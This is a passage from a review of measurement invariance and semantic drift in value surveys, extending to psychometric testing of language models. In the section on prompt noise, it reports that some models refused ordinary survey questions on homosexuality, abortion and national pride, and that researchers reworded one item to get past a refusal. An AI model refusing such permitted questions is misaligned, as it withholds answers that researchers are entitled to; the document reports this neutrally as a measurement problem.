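Drift escapes detection completely only if it is proportional to the loadings. If the fourth item had a loading of 0.4 and its intercept also rose by 0.6, a trait increase of 0.75 would explain only 0.3 of that rise, and the test could detect the remaining 0.3. The researcher would correct that one item by 0.3 and still report a large change in values, because a test of invariance detects only items that have moved relative to one another. This is the statistical counterpart of Davidson's point about local failures of translation.

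### Differential item functioning

For items with two possible answers, such as the question about trusting most people, a straight line is a poor model, since a probability can't go above 1. Item response theory uses an S-shaped curve instead. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, review methods based on the two-parameter logistic model. If $P$ is the probability of agreeing, then

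$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = a_j\theta + d_j + \delta_{jg}$$

The latent trait is now $\theta$, and $a_j$ and $d_j$ correspond to the loading and the intercept. The last term, $\delta_{jg}$, is the item's differential item functioning (DIF), which is zero by definition in the reference group. A DIF of 0.6 multiplies the odds of agreeing by about 1.8. If someone in the reference group has a 50% chance of agreeing, someone in the other group with the same trait level has a 65% chance.

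Psychometricians call such DIF uniform because the odds change by the same factor at every level of the trait. A word that has become milder would produce something like uniform DIF. If $a_j$ also differs between the groups, the DIF is non-uniform, and the gap depends on the respondent's level of the trait. A word that has become ambiguous would be more likely to produce non-uniform DIF.

DIF is a difference in how groups answer an item that remains when people with the same trait are compared. Since nobody can observe the trait, older methods match respondents on their total score. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure, for example, sorts people into bands by total score and compares the two groups' odds of agreeing within each band. But the total includes the drifted items, so respondents with equal totals may not have equal traits. Researchers often try to purify the total by removing suspicious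 items and repeating the analysis. Wallin and Huang point out that this works only if the remaining items are invariant, and reaching a final set of items doesn't show that they are.

### Anchor items

If a researcher knows from another source that one item works the same way in both groups, they can tell drift from real change, at least as long as the loadings are equal. They use the item as an anchor by fixing its DIF at zero, which rules out a shift in the whole scale.

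The danger is in choosing the wrong one. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items whose true DIF is 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, and suppose that the analyst anchors the scale on the last. This subtracts 0.8 from all five values:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Apparent change in trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True DIF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Anchored on item 5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

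The three stable items now seem to have drifted, the worst item looks sound, and the trait appears to have risen by 0.8. Both rows predict the same answers, so the data cannot show that the anchor was bad. (The column for the trait assumes that the groups really have the same average.)

Even without an anchor, the data show how items have moved relative to each other. In both rows, item 5 is 0.2 above item 4 and 0.8 above item 1. But the data don't show which item of a pair moved, which is a serious limitation for short scales. If the two hedonism items of the Human Values Scale shift relative to each other between two eras, the answers can't show whether the word "spoil" or the wording of the other item is responsible. The single trust question has no other item to compare it with.

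The usual remedy in factor analysis is partial invariance, in which the researcher frees the loadings or intercepts that differ and holds the rest equal as anchors. In the parental authority example, this means giving the "terrible" item its own intercept in each era. The other three items have identical means in both eras, so the estimated change in the trait drops from 0.19 to its correct value of zero. Leitgöb and colleagues report that survey data rarely support full invariance, so researchers often use partial invariance.

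Researchers disagree about how many anchors are enough. Two early proposals that Leitgöb and colleagues cite required only two items with equal loadings and intercepts. Some later studies found this insufficient, while simulations from 2019 found that partial invariance works under a range of conditions. More than one anchor is desirable because, as Chen and colleagues show, some shift of the scale will make any chosen item look free of DIF. A second item that fits the same shift is the first sign that the shift might be right, although the two items could also have drifted together.

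### Letting the data choose the anchors

Researchers often don't know in advance which words have kept their meaning. Several methods are meant to find the stable items from the answers themselves, but they all require an extra assumption about the pattern of drift.

Chen and colleagues choose the shift that minimises the sum of the absolute DIF values. In the five-item example, the true values sum to 1.4 and the wrongly anchored ones to 2.6, so the method picks the true values. When all items are equally sensitive to the trait, it is guaranteed to do so if more than half of them are free of DIF. Chen and colleagues defend that assumption for settings such as educational testing, where the organisation running a test wants to find a few faulty questions and replace them. The assumption is less secure for a questionnaire given to models trained on texts a century apart. The models' answers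 can't show whether most of the questionnaire's words have kept their meaning over that time, so this has to be checked against the history of English.

The alignment method, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, rests on a similar idea. It starts from the configural model, in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts, and the groups' trait means and variances can take any values without changing the fit. The method picks the values that leave as few differences in loadings and intercepts as possible, favouring a few large differences over many small ones. For the parental authority scale, it would choose an unchanged trait and one intercept that is off by 0.6 over a trait that has risen by 0.19 and four intercepts that are all somewhat off.

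Alignment has the great advantage of handling dozens of groups at once. *IRT studies of many groups* recommends it for comparing countries, where the scalar model usually fits badly and a researcher would otherwise have to free parameters one by one by hand. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that alignment works when fewer than 20% of the parameters differ, but add that it can work even when half differ, because its success depends on whether the true pattern is the simplest one available.

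Suppose that the intercepts of three of the four authority items drift upwards by 0.6, while the fourth intercept and the trait itself stay the same. But the data fit equally well with a simpler description, in which the trait rises by 0.75 and only the fourth item's intercept changes, falling from 3.0 to 2.4. Alignment would choose this simpler description, so it would flag the one reliable item as faulty and report a large change in values.

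Another approach, Bayesian approximate invariance, does not require any item to match exactly across groups. It assumes that differences between groups are small and centred on zero, and pulls the estimates towards that pattern. This works well when there are many small differences that cancel out. Leitgöb and colleagues advise caution when the differences are large or systematic, because the method then understates how far some items have shifted and makes stable items appear to have shifted too.

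Drift could well be systematic. "Terrible", "awful" and "horrible" have all weakened from words for fear or dread into general complaints, and research on concept creep describes a family of words for harm widening together. A scale built from such words would shift mostly in one direction. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF in one direction among the field's unsolved problems. They advise running the analysis under several plausible assumptions and, if the estimated group difference changes, reporting this rather than choosing the best-fitting model.

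### Drift over time and the cause of a failed test

Educational testers call it item parameter drift when an item's intercept or loading changes from one year to the next. Health researchers study the same thing in patients who answer a questionnaire before and after treatment, and call it response shift. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, match each kind of shift to a part of the factor model. If an item starts or stops loading on a trait, patients have reconceptualised what the item is about. If its loading grows or shrinks, they have reprioritised it, and if its intercept changes, they have recalibrated their answers. Recalibration roughly corresponds to what organisational researchers called beta change, and reconceptualisation to gamma change. Once the model allows for these shifts, any remaining difference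 between the trait means counts as true change.

The model shows only which parameters changed, though these labels suggest that it also shows how the patients' thinking changed. *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* describes patients who answered a general health survey before and after cancer treatment. The question "Have you been a nervous person?" failed the test because patients with the same overall mental health reported less nervousness after treatment than before, and the item's loading had also changed. The English word "nervous" is very unlikely to have changed its meaning during treatment. The patients may have been judging their nervousness against a frightening few months, or they may really have been less nervous while their other symptoms stayed the same.

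Verdam and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which pain scores improve more than other measures of physical health. The patients may have become used to pain and started rating it lower, which would be a response shift, or they may have received painkillers. The factor model gives the same result either way.

This problem is particularly awkward for value items. If the intercept of "It is terrible to disobey one's parents" has risen, the word "terrible" may have become milder, or people may have come to object more strongly to disobedience while their respect for parents in other matters stayed the same. The second would be a real change in values, confined to one item, and freeing the intercept would remove it from the comparison. For a language model, the developer's training could also have caused the rise.

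The statistical model can also produce false DIF. Wallin and Huang describe work on an international mathematics and science test in which the standard symmetric S-shaped curve produced artificial DIF on items whose true curve was asymmetric. An item may also reflect a second trait on which the groups differ, and it will then seem to show DIF if the analysis matches people only on the first trait. Sometimes it is unclear which item is faulty. Verdam and colleagues give the example of two items, on family relations and on friendships, where freeing either intercept improves the fit equally and makes it unnecessary to free the other. They recommend trying different sequences of changes and using outside knowledge to decide between them. For living respondents, this knowledge can come from interviews about how they understood the wording.

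### What a passed test leaves open

Metric invariance means that item loadings are equal across groups, which shows that the items are related to one another in the same way in each group. This does not guarantee that the items mean the same thing to both groups, because items can keep those relations while what they measure changes. Researchers often treat a passed test as evidence of shared meaning, and *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey data, goes too far in saying that metric invariance "guarantees that the measured construct essentially has the same meaning".

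An experiment with Quine's invented word "gavagai" shows how easily this could happen. Arias et al. (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, gave 610 Americans eight statements about whether intelligence can change, but replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", as in "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are." They borrowed the scale from an earlier study by Maul, who had found that such items produce orderly data. When asked afterwards, about 81% of participants said they had given the word a meaning, but the meanings differed. Seventy-seven people had taken it to mean intelligence and 109 personality.

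Within each of these two groups, the answers were as orderly as those to the original scale. A single factor accounted for them, and Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the items of a scale, was 0.97 in both. If the people who read "gavagai" as intelligence had lived in one century and those who read it as personality in another, a researcher could not have told from the structure of their answers that they meant different things. Whether the two groups would also pass the metric and scalar tests depends on their loadings and intercepts, but both can match even when the groups mean different things.

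Questions outside the scale revealed the difference in interpretation. All the participants also answered the original statements about intelligence. Their scores on the two versions correlated at 0.94 among those who had read "gavagai" as intelligence and at 0.65 among those who had read it as personality. Asking participants directly what the word meant separated the two groups even more simply.

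A model can also fit well when the items have no meaning. In their second study, Arias et al. asked 548 people how accurately invented adjectives such as "cethonit" and "wirington" described them. A one-factor model fitted almost perfectly, with a CFI of 0.99, whereas a real scale of extraversion reached only 0.85 before the researchers adjusted the model. Further analysis of the answers to the invented words found three kinds of respondent, who tended to choose the midpoint, to disagree, or to answer more or less at random, so the apparent trait was a mixture of response biases. Two groups of language models with the same biases might likewise pass a test of invariance, whatever their values.

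"Gavagai" may be a special case, because the same strange word appeared in all eight items and any reading of it affected them all together. If a scale instead expresses the same value in eight different vocabularies, the test would miss drift only if the items' meanings shifted in step and in proportion to their loadings. That would be a considerable coincidence unless the drift had a shared cause, such as the answer labels or a general softening of strong words. Passing the test is therefore much better evidence against drift for a scale with varied wording than for one that repeats a single key word.

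## How well human value surveys compare across countries and decades

Researchers who compare a language model with several human populations need scores that are comparable across those populations. Survey methodologists have tested whether scores from the European Social Survey and the World Values Survey are comparable across countries. The Schwartz values, measured in the European Social Survey, did better in these tests than the indices built from the World Values Survey, but neither set as a whole passed the test for comparing averages across all the countries.

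### The Schwartz values in 20 countries

Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested the 21-item scale on 39,596 people from the first round of the European Social Survey, in 2002 and 2003. They first fitted a model of Schwartz's ten values to each country separately. In every country, at least two pairs of values were so closely correlated that the model couldn't separate them. Merging these pairs left between five and eight distinct values, depending on the country. Of the 61 merged pairs, 59 were neighbours in Schwartz's theory, which arranges the values in a circle with similar motives side by side, so the result is consistent with the theory. But a chart of ten separate scores shows more detail than this short questionnaire can reliably measure.

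For the joint analysis, Davidov and colleagues used seven values, merging power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. They also let four items reflect a second value, which raised the configural model's CFI from 0.879 to 0.914. Forcing the loadings to be equal across countries lowered the CFI to 0.905, just within the customary limit of a 0.01 drop. Forcing the intercepts to be equal as well lowered it to 0.816, a drop almost nine times the limit. The RMSEA rose by only 0.004, so a researcher using that index alone would have accepted equal intercepts. Davidov and colleagues concluded that researchers can compare how values relate to age or voting across all 20 countries, but not how important each value is on average.

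The model fit smaller sets of countries better. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues got an acceptable fit after letting the intercepts of five items differ between the countries, including those about being modest and being loyal to friends. The largest difference was in security, which Spaniards rated 0.91 points higher on the six-point scale. However, only two items measure security, and Davidov and colleagues assumed that both work the same way in the two countries. Both items use the word "safety" in English. If the Spanish word for it is warmer or more urgent than the Danish one, ratings on both items will shift together, and the shift will look like a difference in values.

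### The World Values Survey indices

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel use the World Values Survey to place countries on a two-axis cultural map. In Welzel's version, one axis is emancipative values, an index of twelve items about autonomy, equality, choice and voice. Alemán and Woods concluded in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016) that the survey's value orientations are not very comparable except among a few advanced post-industrial democracies. They could not get a model to converge for all 98 countries together. Rudnev had the same problem in an earlier attempt, which he describes in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016).

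In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) grouped the countries into Welzel's ten cultural zones, such as Latin America and the Islamic East. The index failed even configural invariance. In the survey's sixth wave, the model did not converge in five zones until Sokolov dropped the item about protecting freedom of speech, and in three until he dropped the one about giving men priority when jobs are scarce. The method may explain part of the failure, because the autonomy and voice items ask people to choose or rank priorities, and ordinary factor analysis isn't designed for rankings. But the equality items also failed, even though they use ordinary rating scales.

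Only the choice component did reasonably well. For its three items, respondents rate how justifiable abortion, divorce and homosexuality are on a scale from 1 to 10. This table compares the component's CFI with the Schwartz scale's.

| Scale | Groups | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, seven merged values | 20 countries | 0.914 | 0.905 | 0.816 |
| Choice, three items | 10 cultural zones | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.557 |

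The perfect configural score means little, because a one-factor model with three items has enough free parameters to fit almost any answers. The choice measure fails both of the stricter tests by the usual cut-offs. It passed the approximate Bayesian test, which tolerates small differences, across the ten zones when Sokolov allowed loadings and intercepts to vary by roughly 0.2 either way. But when he used homosexuality instead of divorce as the anchor item, the model failed until he allowed larger differences.

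Sokolov also compared individual countries within each wave. In the two waves with the worst fit, the most unusual countries were all majority-Muslim, among them Pakistan, Algeria and Jordan. In most of them, acceptance of homosexuality had little connection with acceptance of abortion and divorce. Sokolov points out that Islamic law forbids homosexual activity but permits abortion and divorce in some circumstances, and that some respondents may be afraid to give a tolerant answer. Neither explanation involves a different understanding of the word "homosexuality", so a failed invariance test isn't enough to diagnose semantic drift.

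### "Most people" and "democracy"

The standard trust question is a single item, so Delhey, Newton and Welzel had to study it without an invariance test. Their 2011 study used World Values Survey data from 51 countries. The survey also asked how much respondents trusted familiar groups, such as family and neighbours, and unfamiliar ones, such as people of another religion or nationality. The researchers checked which of these answers correlated with trusting "most people".

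A person who trusts only acquaintances and a person who trusts strangers can both answer that most people can be trusted. In 41 of the countries surveyed, trust in "most people" was associated mainly with trust in unfamiliar groups, as the question's designers intended. But respondents seemed to have a narrower circle of people in mind in Confucian countries and a wider one in rich countries. When the researchers adjusted for this, some countries' positions in the trust rankings changed dramatically.

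"Democracy" is a more extreme case, because people can use the word to mean opposite things. Large majorities almost everywhere say they want to live in a democracy. The World Values Survey also asks which features are essential to democracy. The list includes free elections and civil rights, but also obedience to rulers and the army taking over when the government is incompetent. Kirsch and Welzel reported in 2019 that many people consider such authoritarian features essential. When these people say they support democracy, they may be expressing support for autocracy, so people with opposite values can give the same answer, as can happen with the "discriminating" item.

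In both cases the researchers found the problem by asking respondents more questions. The meaning of those questions could also have drifted, and Sokolov later tested the democracy questions for invariance in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*. But a follow-up question about the army is much harder to misread than the word "democracy".

### Comparisons across decades

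Comparing a country with its own past seems easier than comparing it with its neighbours. Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, found metric and scalar invariance between the first two rounds of the European Social Survey in each of 19 countries, so each country's averages can be compared across those rounds. However, the rounds were only about two years apart, and small changes can accumulate over many rounds.

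Ippel, Gelissen and Moors studied a longer period, testing Inglehart's four-item measure of postmaterialism in ten Western European countries between 1976 and 1997. The measure asks people to rank national goals such as maintaining order and protecting freedom of speech. According to Sokolov, it was invariant over time in every country except Denmark, but not between countries. A general softening of labels such as "strongly agree" can't affect rankings, but a change in what one goal's wording suggests still could.

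Intelligence tests give a less encouraging result. Average scores rose for much of the twentieth century, and in 2004 Wicherts and colleagues examined whether the underlying abilities had also risen by comparing earlier and later cohorts on five tests. The gaps between cohorts ranged from about a decade to six decades, the longest being between Estonian schoolchildren of the 1930s and the 1990s. Invariance failed, so the higher scores did not simply reflect higher levels of the abilities the tests were supposed to measure. Changes in word meaning or use could contribute to this. If a rare word becomes common, a vocabulary question gets easier even though nobody's verbal ability has improved.

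Value questionnaires may be more vulnerable than intelligence tests to changes in word meaning, since more of their items depend on evaluative words. The postmaterialism result suggests that some questionnaires can still remain comparable over two decades in one country. It provides little evidence about comparisons with 1880, because there are no survey respondents from that time to test.

### Whether a failed test matters

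Welzel, who helped document the trust and democracy problems, is also a prominent critic of invariance testing. In 2021 he and several colleagues argued that failed tests don't settle whether a question means different things to different groups, and that the failures don't matter for research. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

The case for "inconclusive" rests on the arithmetic of closed scales. If a country's average is $m$ on a scale from 1 to 10, the variance of its answers cannot exceed

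$$(m - 1)(10 - m)$$

On a scale from 1 to 10, the standard deviation can be as large as 4.5 when the average answer is 5.5, but only about 2.1 when the average is 1.5. In a country where nearly everyone says that homosexuality is never justifiable, mild and fierce opponents both have to answer 1, so their answers don't show how much they differ. The item's factor loading falls as a result, even though everyone understands the question the same way.

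Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, dispute this argument about weak correlations. Statistical models designed for ordered answers, such as item response models with S-shaped curves, can allow for crowding at the end of a scale. Welzel still seems right that a failed test doesn't prove a difference in meaning, and the Muslim-majority countries show the same thing. But crowding distorts the scores whatever causes it. It makes mild and fierce opponents look identical, so even a researcher who knows that no word has changed meaning can't recover the difference from their raw averages.

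Whether "inconsequential" is right depends on the kind of index. The factor model in the previous section is reflective, meaning the latent trait produces the answers, so the items should correlate. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, contrasts this with formative measures, where the items make up the construct and the test of quality is how well the total predicts other things. For example, a house and a savings account both count towards household wealth, even if people with expensive houses don't tend to have large savings.

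Welzel regards emancipative values as formative. He explains, in a reply reproduced in Rudnev's *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), that two countries can reach similar totals through different mixtures of answers, and that the mixtures are substitutable if the totals are associated with the same outcomes. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), Welzel and Inglehart therefore proposed judging an index mainly by its correlations with external variables. Emancipative values correlate strongly with such variables between countries, even though the items correlate weakly with one another among individuals. Meuleman and colleagues reply that Welzel's group has not given enough theoretical reason to treat values as formative.

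Sokolov tried to show by simulation that bias alone can produce strong correlations between countries. He divided 100,000 simulated respondents among 100 countries and gave them two weakly related attitudes, so that the country averages correlated at about 0.25. When he added small, related biases to each country's averages on the two attitudes, the correlation rose to 0.55. The simulation probably exaggerates the danger, because he assigned respondents to countries at random. The countries therefore differed far less at first than real countries do, and even a tiny bias could dominate those differences.

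Sokolov's analysis of real data found a smaller effect. Inglehart, Puranen and Welzel had reported that people in countries with stronger pro-choice values are less willing to fight for their country. When Sokolov repeated the analysis with averages from the approximate Bayesian model, the relationship remained, though the raw averages had overstated it by about 13%. Across the last four waves, the raw and corrected averages for choice correlated at 0.82 to 0.94. That is high enough to preserve many broad patterns, but a particular country could still rank much too high or too low.

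A strong external correlation can also hide differences in how an index's components affect an outcome. In another of Sokolov's simulations, three related values affect an outcome, two positively and one negatively. An index that adds them up still predicts the outcome well, so a researcher who judges the index by that correlation won't learn that one of the values works in the opposite direction.

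Other critics object to making invariance a precondition for comparison. Robitzsch and Lüdtke argued in 2023 that an item which works differently in two groups may still belong to the concept, and that removing its influence changes what the researcher is comparing. This objection is serious for values, because a change confined to one item may be a real change in values. Funder and Gardiner complained in 2024 that the standard is so hard to meet that it discourages cross-cultural research. That may well be true, but the difficulty of meeting the standard doesn't make the comparisons that fail it more accurate.

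A more useful approach is to ask how much a failure changes the particular result. In *Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest*, Oberski proposes a way to estimate how far a quantity of interest would move if the researcher freed a given restriction. In the parental authority example, the restriction on the drifted item's intercept matters a great deal for comparing the two eras, but hardly at all for testing whether respect for parents increases with age within each era.

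Welzel's argument is of limited use to AI research. He and Inglehart validate an index by relating it to outcomes across dozens of countries, such as how democratic they are. A language model has no institutions or wars to correlate with its score, and a study that places it closer to Sweden than to Bulgaria relies on comparing the levels of their answers.

### Models scored against European respondents

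Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral with 50,116 people in the European Social Survey of 2023–24. They asked each model every question 20 times in English and kept its most frequent answer. For a respondent's answer $a_p$, a model's answer $a_m$ and a question with $R$ possible answers, the alignment score is

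$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_p - a_m|}{R}$$

They averaged this over the 45 questions that all ten models had answered. The models averaged between 0.58 and 0.75, and all matched some populations better than others. The models matched Swedes best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of about 0.09. Within the pooled sample, the gap between people who felt best off and worst off on their household income was about 0.04.

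Wightman and colleagues acknowledge that differences between languages could affect the comparison. They cite Davidov and colleagues, and Alemán and Woods, as suggesting that the concepts are "sufficiently stable" across these countries. But Wightman and colleagues' score depends on how high or low people answer, and comparing such scores requires scalar invariance, which the Schwartz scale did not meet. The 2008 study also did not cover 12 of the 30 countries, including Bulgaria. The question set includes the "most people" item, so any difference in whom respondents count as most people directly affects the score.

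A few drifted words can't explain the whole gap between Sweden and Bulgaria, although they could easily reorder countries with similar alignment scores. If every question had six options and a translated word moved everyone's answer in one country a full step further from the model's, that item would lower the country's alignment by 1/6 divided by 45, or about 0.004. It would take about 24 such items to produce the whole gap.

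Differences in how people use the scale could affect many items at once. Centring the scores would correct for some of this, but Wightman and colleagues use raw answers. They did check one response style by calculating how an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint would score with each group. The imaginary model did not reproduce the main pattern, but they think a preference for moderate or extreme answers may explain part of it, especially for two models that tended towards the midpoint.

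Comparisons between models may be safer than comparisons with populations. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) tested twenty models on the two Inglehart–Welzel axes, using new scenarios in which the model chooses between two reasonable actions. The ranking of the models remained stable when the topic, the model's role, the sampling temperature or the language (English or Russian) changed, even though the scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A benchmark like this can show that one model leans further towards a pole than another, but it can't place either model among the countries on the map, whose own positions are uncertain.

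### Forecasting value answers

Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, trained language models to predict a group's answers in the next wave of the World Values Survey from the group's description and its answers in the previous wave. A second version also used information about major events between the waves. They used three waves from China and the United States, between 2006 and 2018, and divided respondents by sex, age, education and income into 28 Chinese and 23 American groups. The best results improved on the baseline by 31% for questions used in training and 34% for new ones.

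Pi and colleagues justify comparing the three waves by the "semantic stability" of the questions that appear in all of them. Identical wording doesn't guarantee that a question keeps its meaning, but the European findings suggest that comparing answers a decade apart within one country is relatively safe. Drift isn't an error when the goal is to predict answers, because a good forecast should include any fall in agreement that comes from people reading a question differently.

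The researchers describe the changes as value evolution and conclude that American groups are more volatile than Chinese ones. Both claims are open to question because the researchers record only the most common answer in each group. On a question with two options, a group that moves from 51% agreement to 49% counts as having changed, while one that moves from 90% to 60% doesn't. A slight change in how people read a word could flip the first group's recorded answer. Comparing volatility also requires the questions to be equally sensitive in both countries. The trust question gives reason to doubt that they are, because "most people" covers a narrower circle in Confucian countries than in rich Western ones.

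## Whether a language model's answers form a measurable trait

A respondent who ticks 3 for every item on a questionnaire would get the same score if every word meant its opposite. Semantic drift can't affect that respondent's answers, and comparing the items can't reveal the drift. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 language models, and five of them chose the same number for every item. Most models vary their answers more, so a researcher studying drift has to find out how much the differences between models depend on what the items say.

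### Separating trait from response bias

Reverse-keyed items help show whether a model tends to agree with statements regardless of their content. In a measure of neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed, because agreement raises the score, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreement lowers it. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) found that three models of the time often agreed with both kinds. After they flipped the scores of the reverse-keyed items, both kinds should have given the same average, but on a five-point scale the forward-keyed average was higher by 0.6 points for GPT-4 and by about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Among about a million people who took the test online, the average gap was close to zero.

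Meyer and colleagues built a measurement model around the same idea. Respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ the latent trait, $b$ the response bias and $\varepsilon$ noise. The sign $k$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Apart from noise, a respondent's mean answer is $\theta + b$ on forward-keyed items and $2m - \theta + b$ on reverse-keyed items. A higher trait therefore moves the two means in opposite directions, while a higher bias moves them in the same direction. This table uses invented answers to two items of each kind on a scale from 1 to 5.

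| Case | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|
| Trait of 4, no bias | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Trait rises to 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Bias rises to 1 | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| The wording of one forward-keyed item becomes milder | 5, 4 | 2, 2 |

With only the forward-keyed items, nobody could tell the second case from the third.

If there are enough items for the noise to average out, each of the two means has variance $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$ across respondents, and their covariance is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$. The correlation $\rho$ between the means is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of each mean's variance.

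For neuroticism, Meyer and colleagues found a correlation of −0.82 among 20,993 people, which gives a bias share of 9%, and +0.68 among the 56 models, which gives 84%. Across all five personality traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Leaving out the five models that never varied their answers lowered the models' correlations somewhat, but all stayed positive.

Anything that moves both means in the same direction counts as bias under this measure. That includes a model's disagreement with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" on the grounds that it has no emotions, even though those answers reflect what the sentences mean. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that many of the items presuppose a body or a will. The high share of bias therefore doesn't prove that the models' answers were unrelated to the items' content. Their results on risk are harder to explain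 this way, because some of those instruments ask for a choice between lotteries, with the riskier option labelled A in some problems and B in others.

Of the 29 instruments, five measured personality and 24 measured risk. On those with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers were very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero. The higher the proportion of reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models' answers were (a correlation of −0.95, against −0.41 in people). A high alpha on a scale whose items are all keyed in the same direction is therefore no evidence that a model has the trait.

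More capable models generally showed less bias, but size made little difference among the 46 open-weight models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open-weight ones, and they matched the typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness. Meyer and colleagues collected the proprietary models' answers in April and May 2026, and later models may well show less bias. Some models favoured high numbers and others low ones, so a trained tendency to agree can't fully explain the bias.

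### Bias in value questionnaires

None of the 29 instruments measures values, and nobody has yet shown that the same shares apply to instruments that do. But the design of value questionnaires is a reason to worry. In the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, agreeing with any of the 57 items, such as "It is important to him/her to have a good time" (quoted in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, 2025), counts in favour of the value. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire also has no reverse-keyed items, so an upward bias of half a point per item would add 3 points out of 30 to every foundation, and the model would appear to care more about all of them, including purity and authority.

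The Schwartz questionnaire is partly protected because researchers centre its scores, as *AI and My Values* (2026) does for the 19 values in the 57-item version. The bias $b$ raises each value's average and the respondent's overall mean equally, so centring removes it and leaves the respondent's relative priorities. A model that answers 3 throughout gets a centred score of zero for all 19 values, which may look like a balanced outlook but contains no information. Centring also fails if the bias depends on the topic. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that earlier research found topic-dependent bias in models' answers to the World Values Survey, along with too little variation.

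Response bias can also imitate drift. In the third case in the table, a researcher who trusts the forward-keyed items will conclude that the trait has risen to 5 and expect answers of 1 on the reverse-keyed items, but the actual answers are 3. Both items will seem to have shifted by two points, and the researcher may look for words in them that have changed meaning. Drift can also be mistaken for response bias. The formulas are based on the assumption that every item works equally well, so in the fourth case they attribute half of the effect of the milder wording to the trait and half to bias.

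### Noise from prompts and repetition

Even an answer that depends on an item's content may change when the researcher rewrites the instructions around it. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compared this kind of noise with the differences between models. They put the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map to twelve models and calculated, for each model and question,

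$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}$$

The first term is the standard deviation over ten repetitions of one prompt, and the second is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the instructions. The denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. If the ratio exceeds 1, the noise in one model's answers is greater than the spread between models.

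The measure exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where it could be calculated. The question of whether abortion is justifiable had the worst median, 1.38. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 alternative prompts. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

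The 49 cases somewhat overstate the problem. If the two sources of noise are independent, adding their standard deviations exaggerates the total: 0.3 and 0.6 give 0.9 instead of about 0.67. The ratio also describes a single run of the questionnaire, and a researcher can reduce the noise by averaging over many prompts. But a low ratio is weak evidence too, because a model that always answers 10 has no noise, and stable response biases make the denominator larger. Nguyen and Ahmad describe the ratio as a test of reliability, not validity.

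Refusals leave gaps in the answers to the questions that matter most for values. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion under every prompt, and AceGPT, a model designed for Arabic, refused the question about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad at first reworded the question about the importance of God to get around a refusal. The reworded question had a median ratio of 1.45, which fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording.

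In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established scales for sexism and racism, along with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and tested whether their answers stayed the same when the answer options were reversed. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism scale. Paraphrasing the items changed the answers much less, and most models were about as consistent across paraphrases as a comparison group of 150 people. Researchers who ignored option order in a drift study of these models could easily mistake its effect for a change in meaning.

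### Whether the answers match behaviour

Jung and colleagues also checked whether the scores predicted what the models did. For sexism, they counted stereotypically gendered words in reference letters for men and women. For racism, they compared the neighbourhoods a model recommended to Black and white users, and for morality they examined its advice on everyday dilemmas. The scales correlated with each other roughly as they do in people, but their correlations with behaviour were at best weakly positive, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models that behaved with more bias tended to have less biased scores. This may be because a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. Each scale had only one matching task, so a different task might have produced a more positive correlation.

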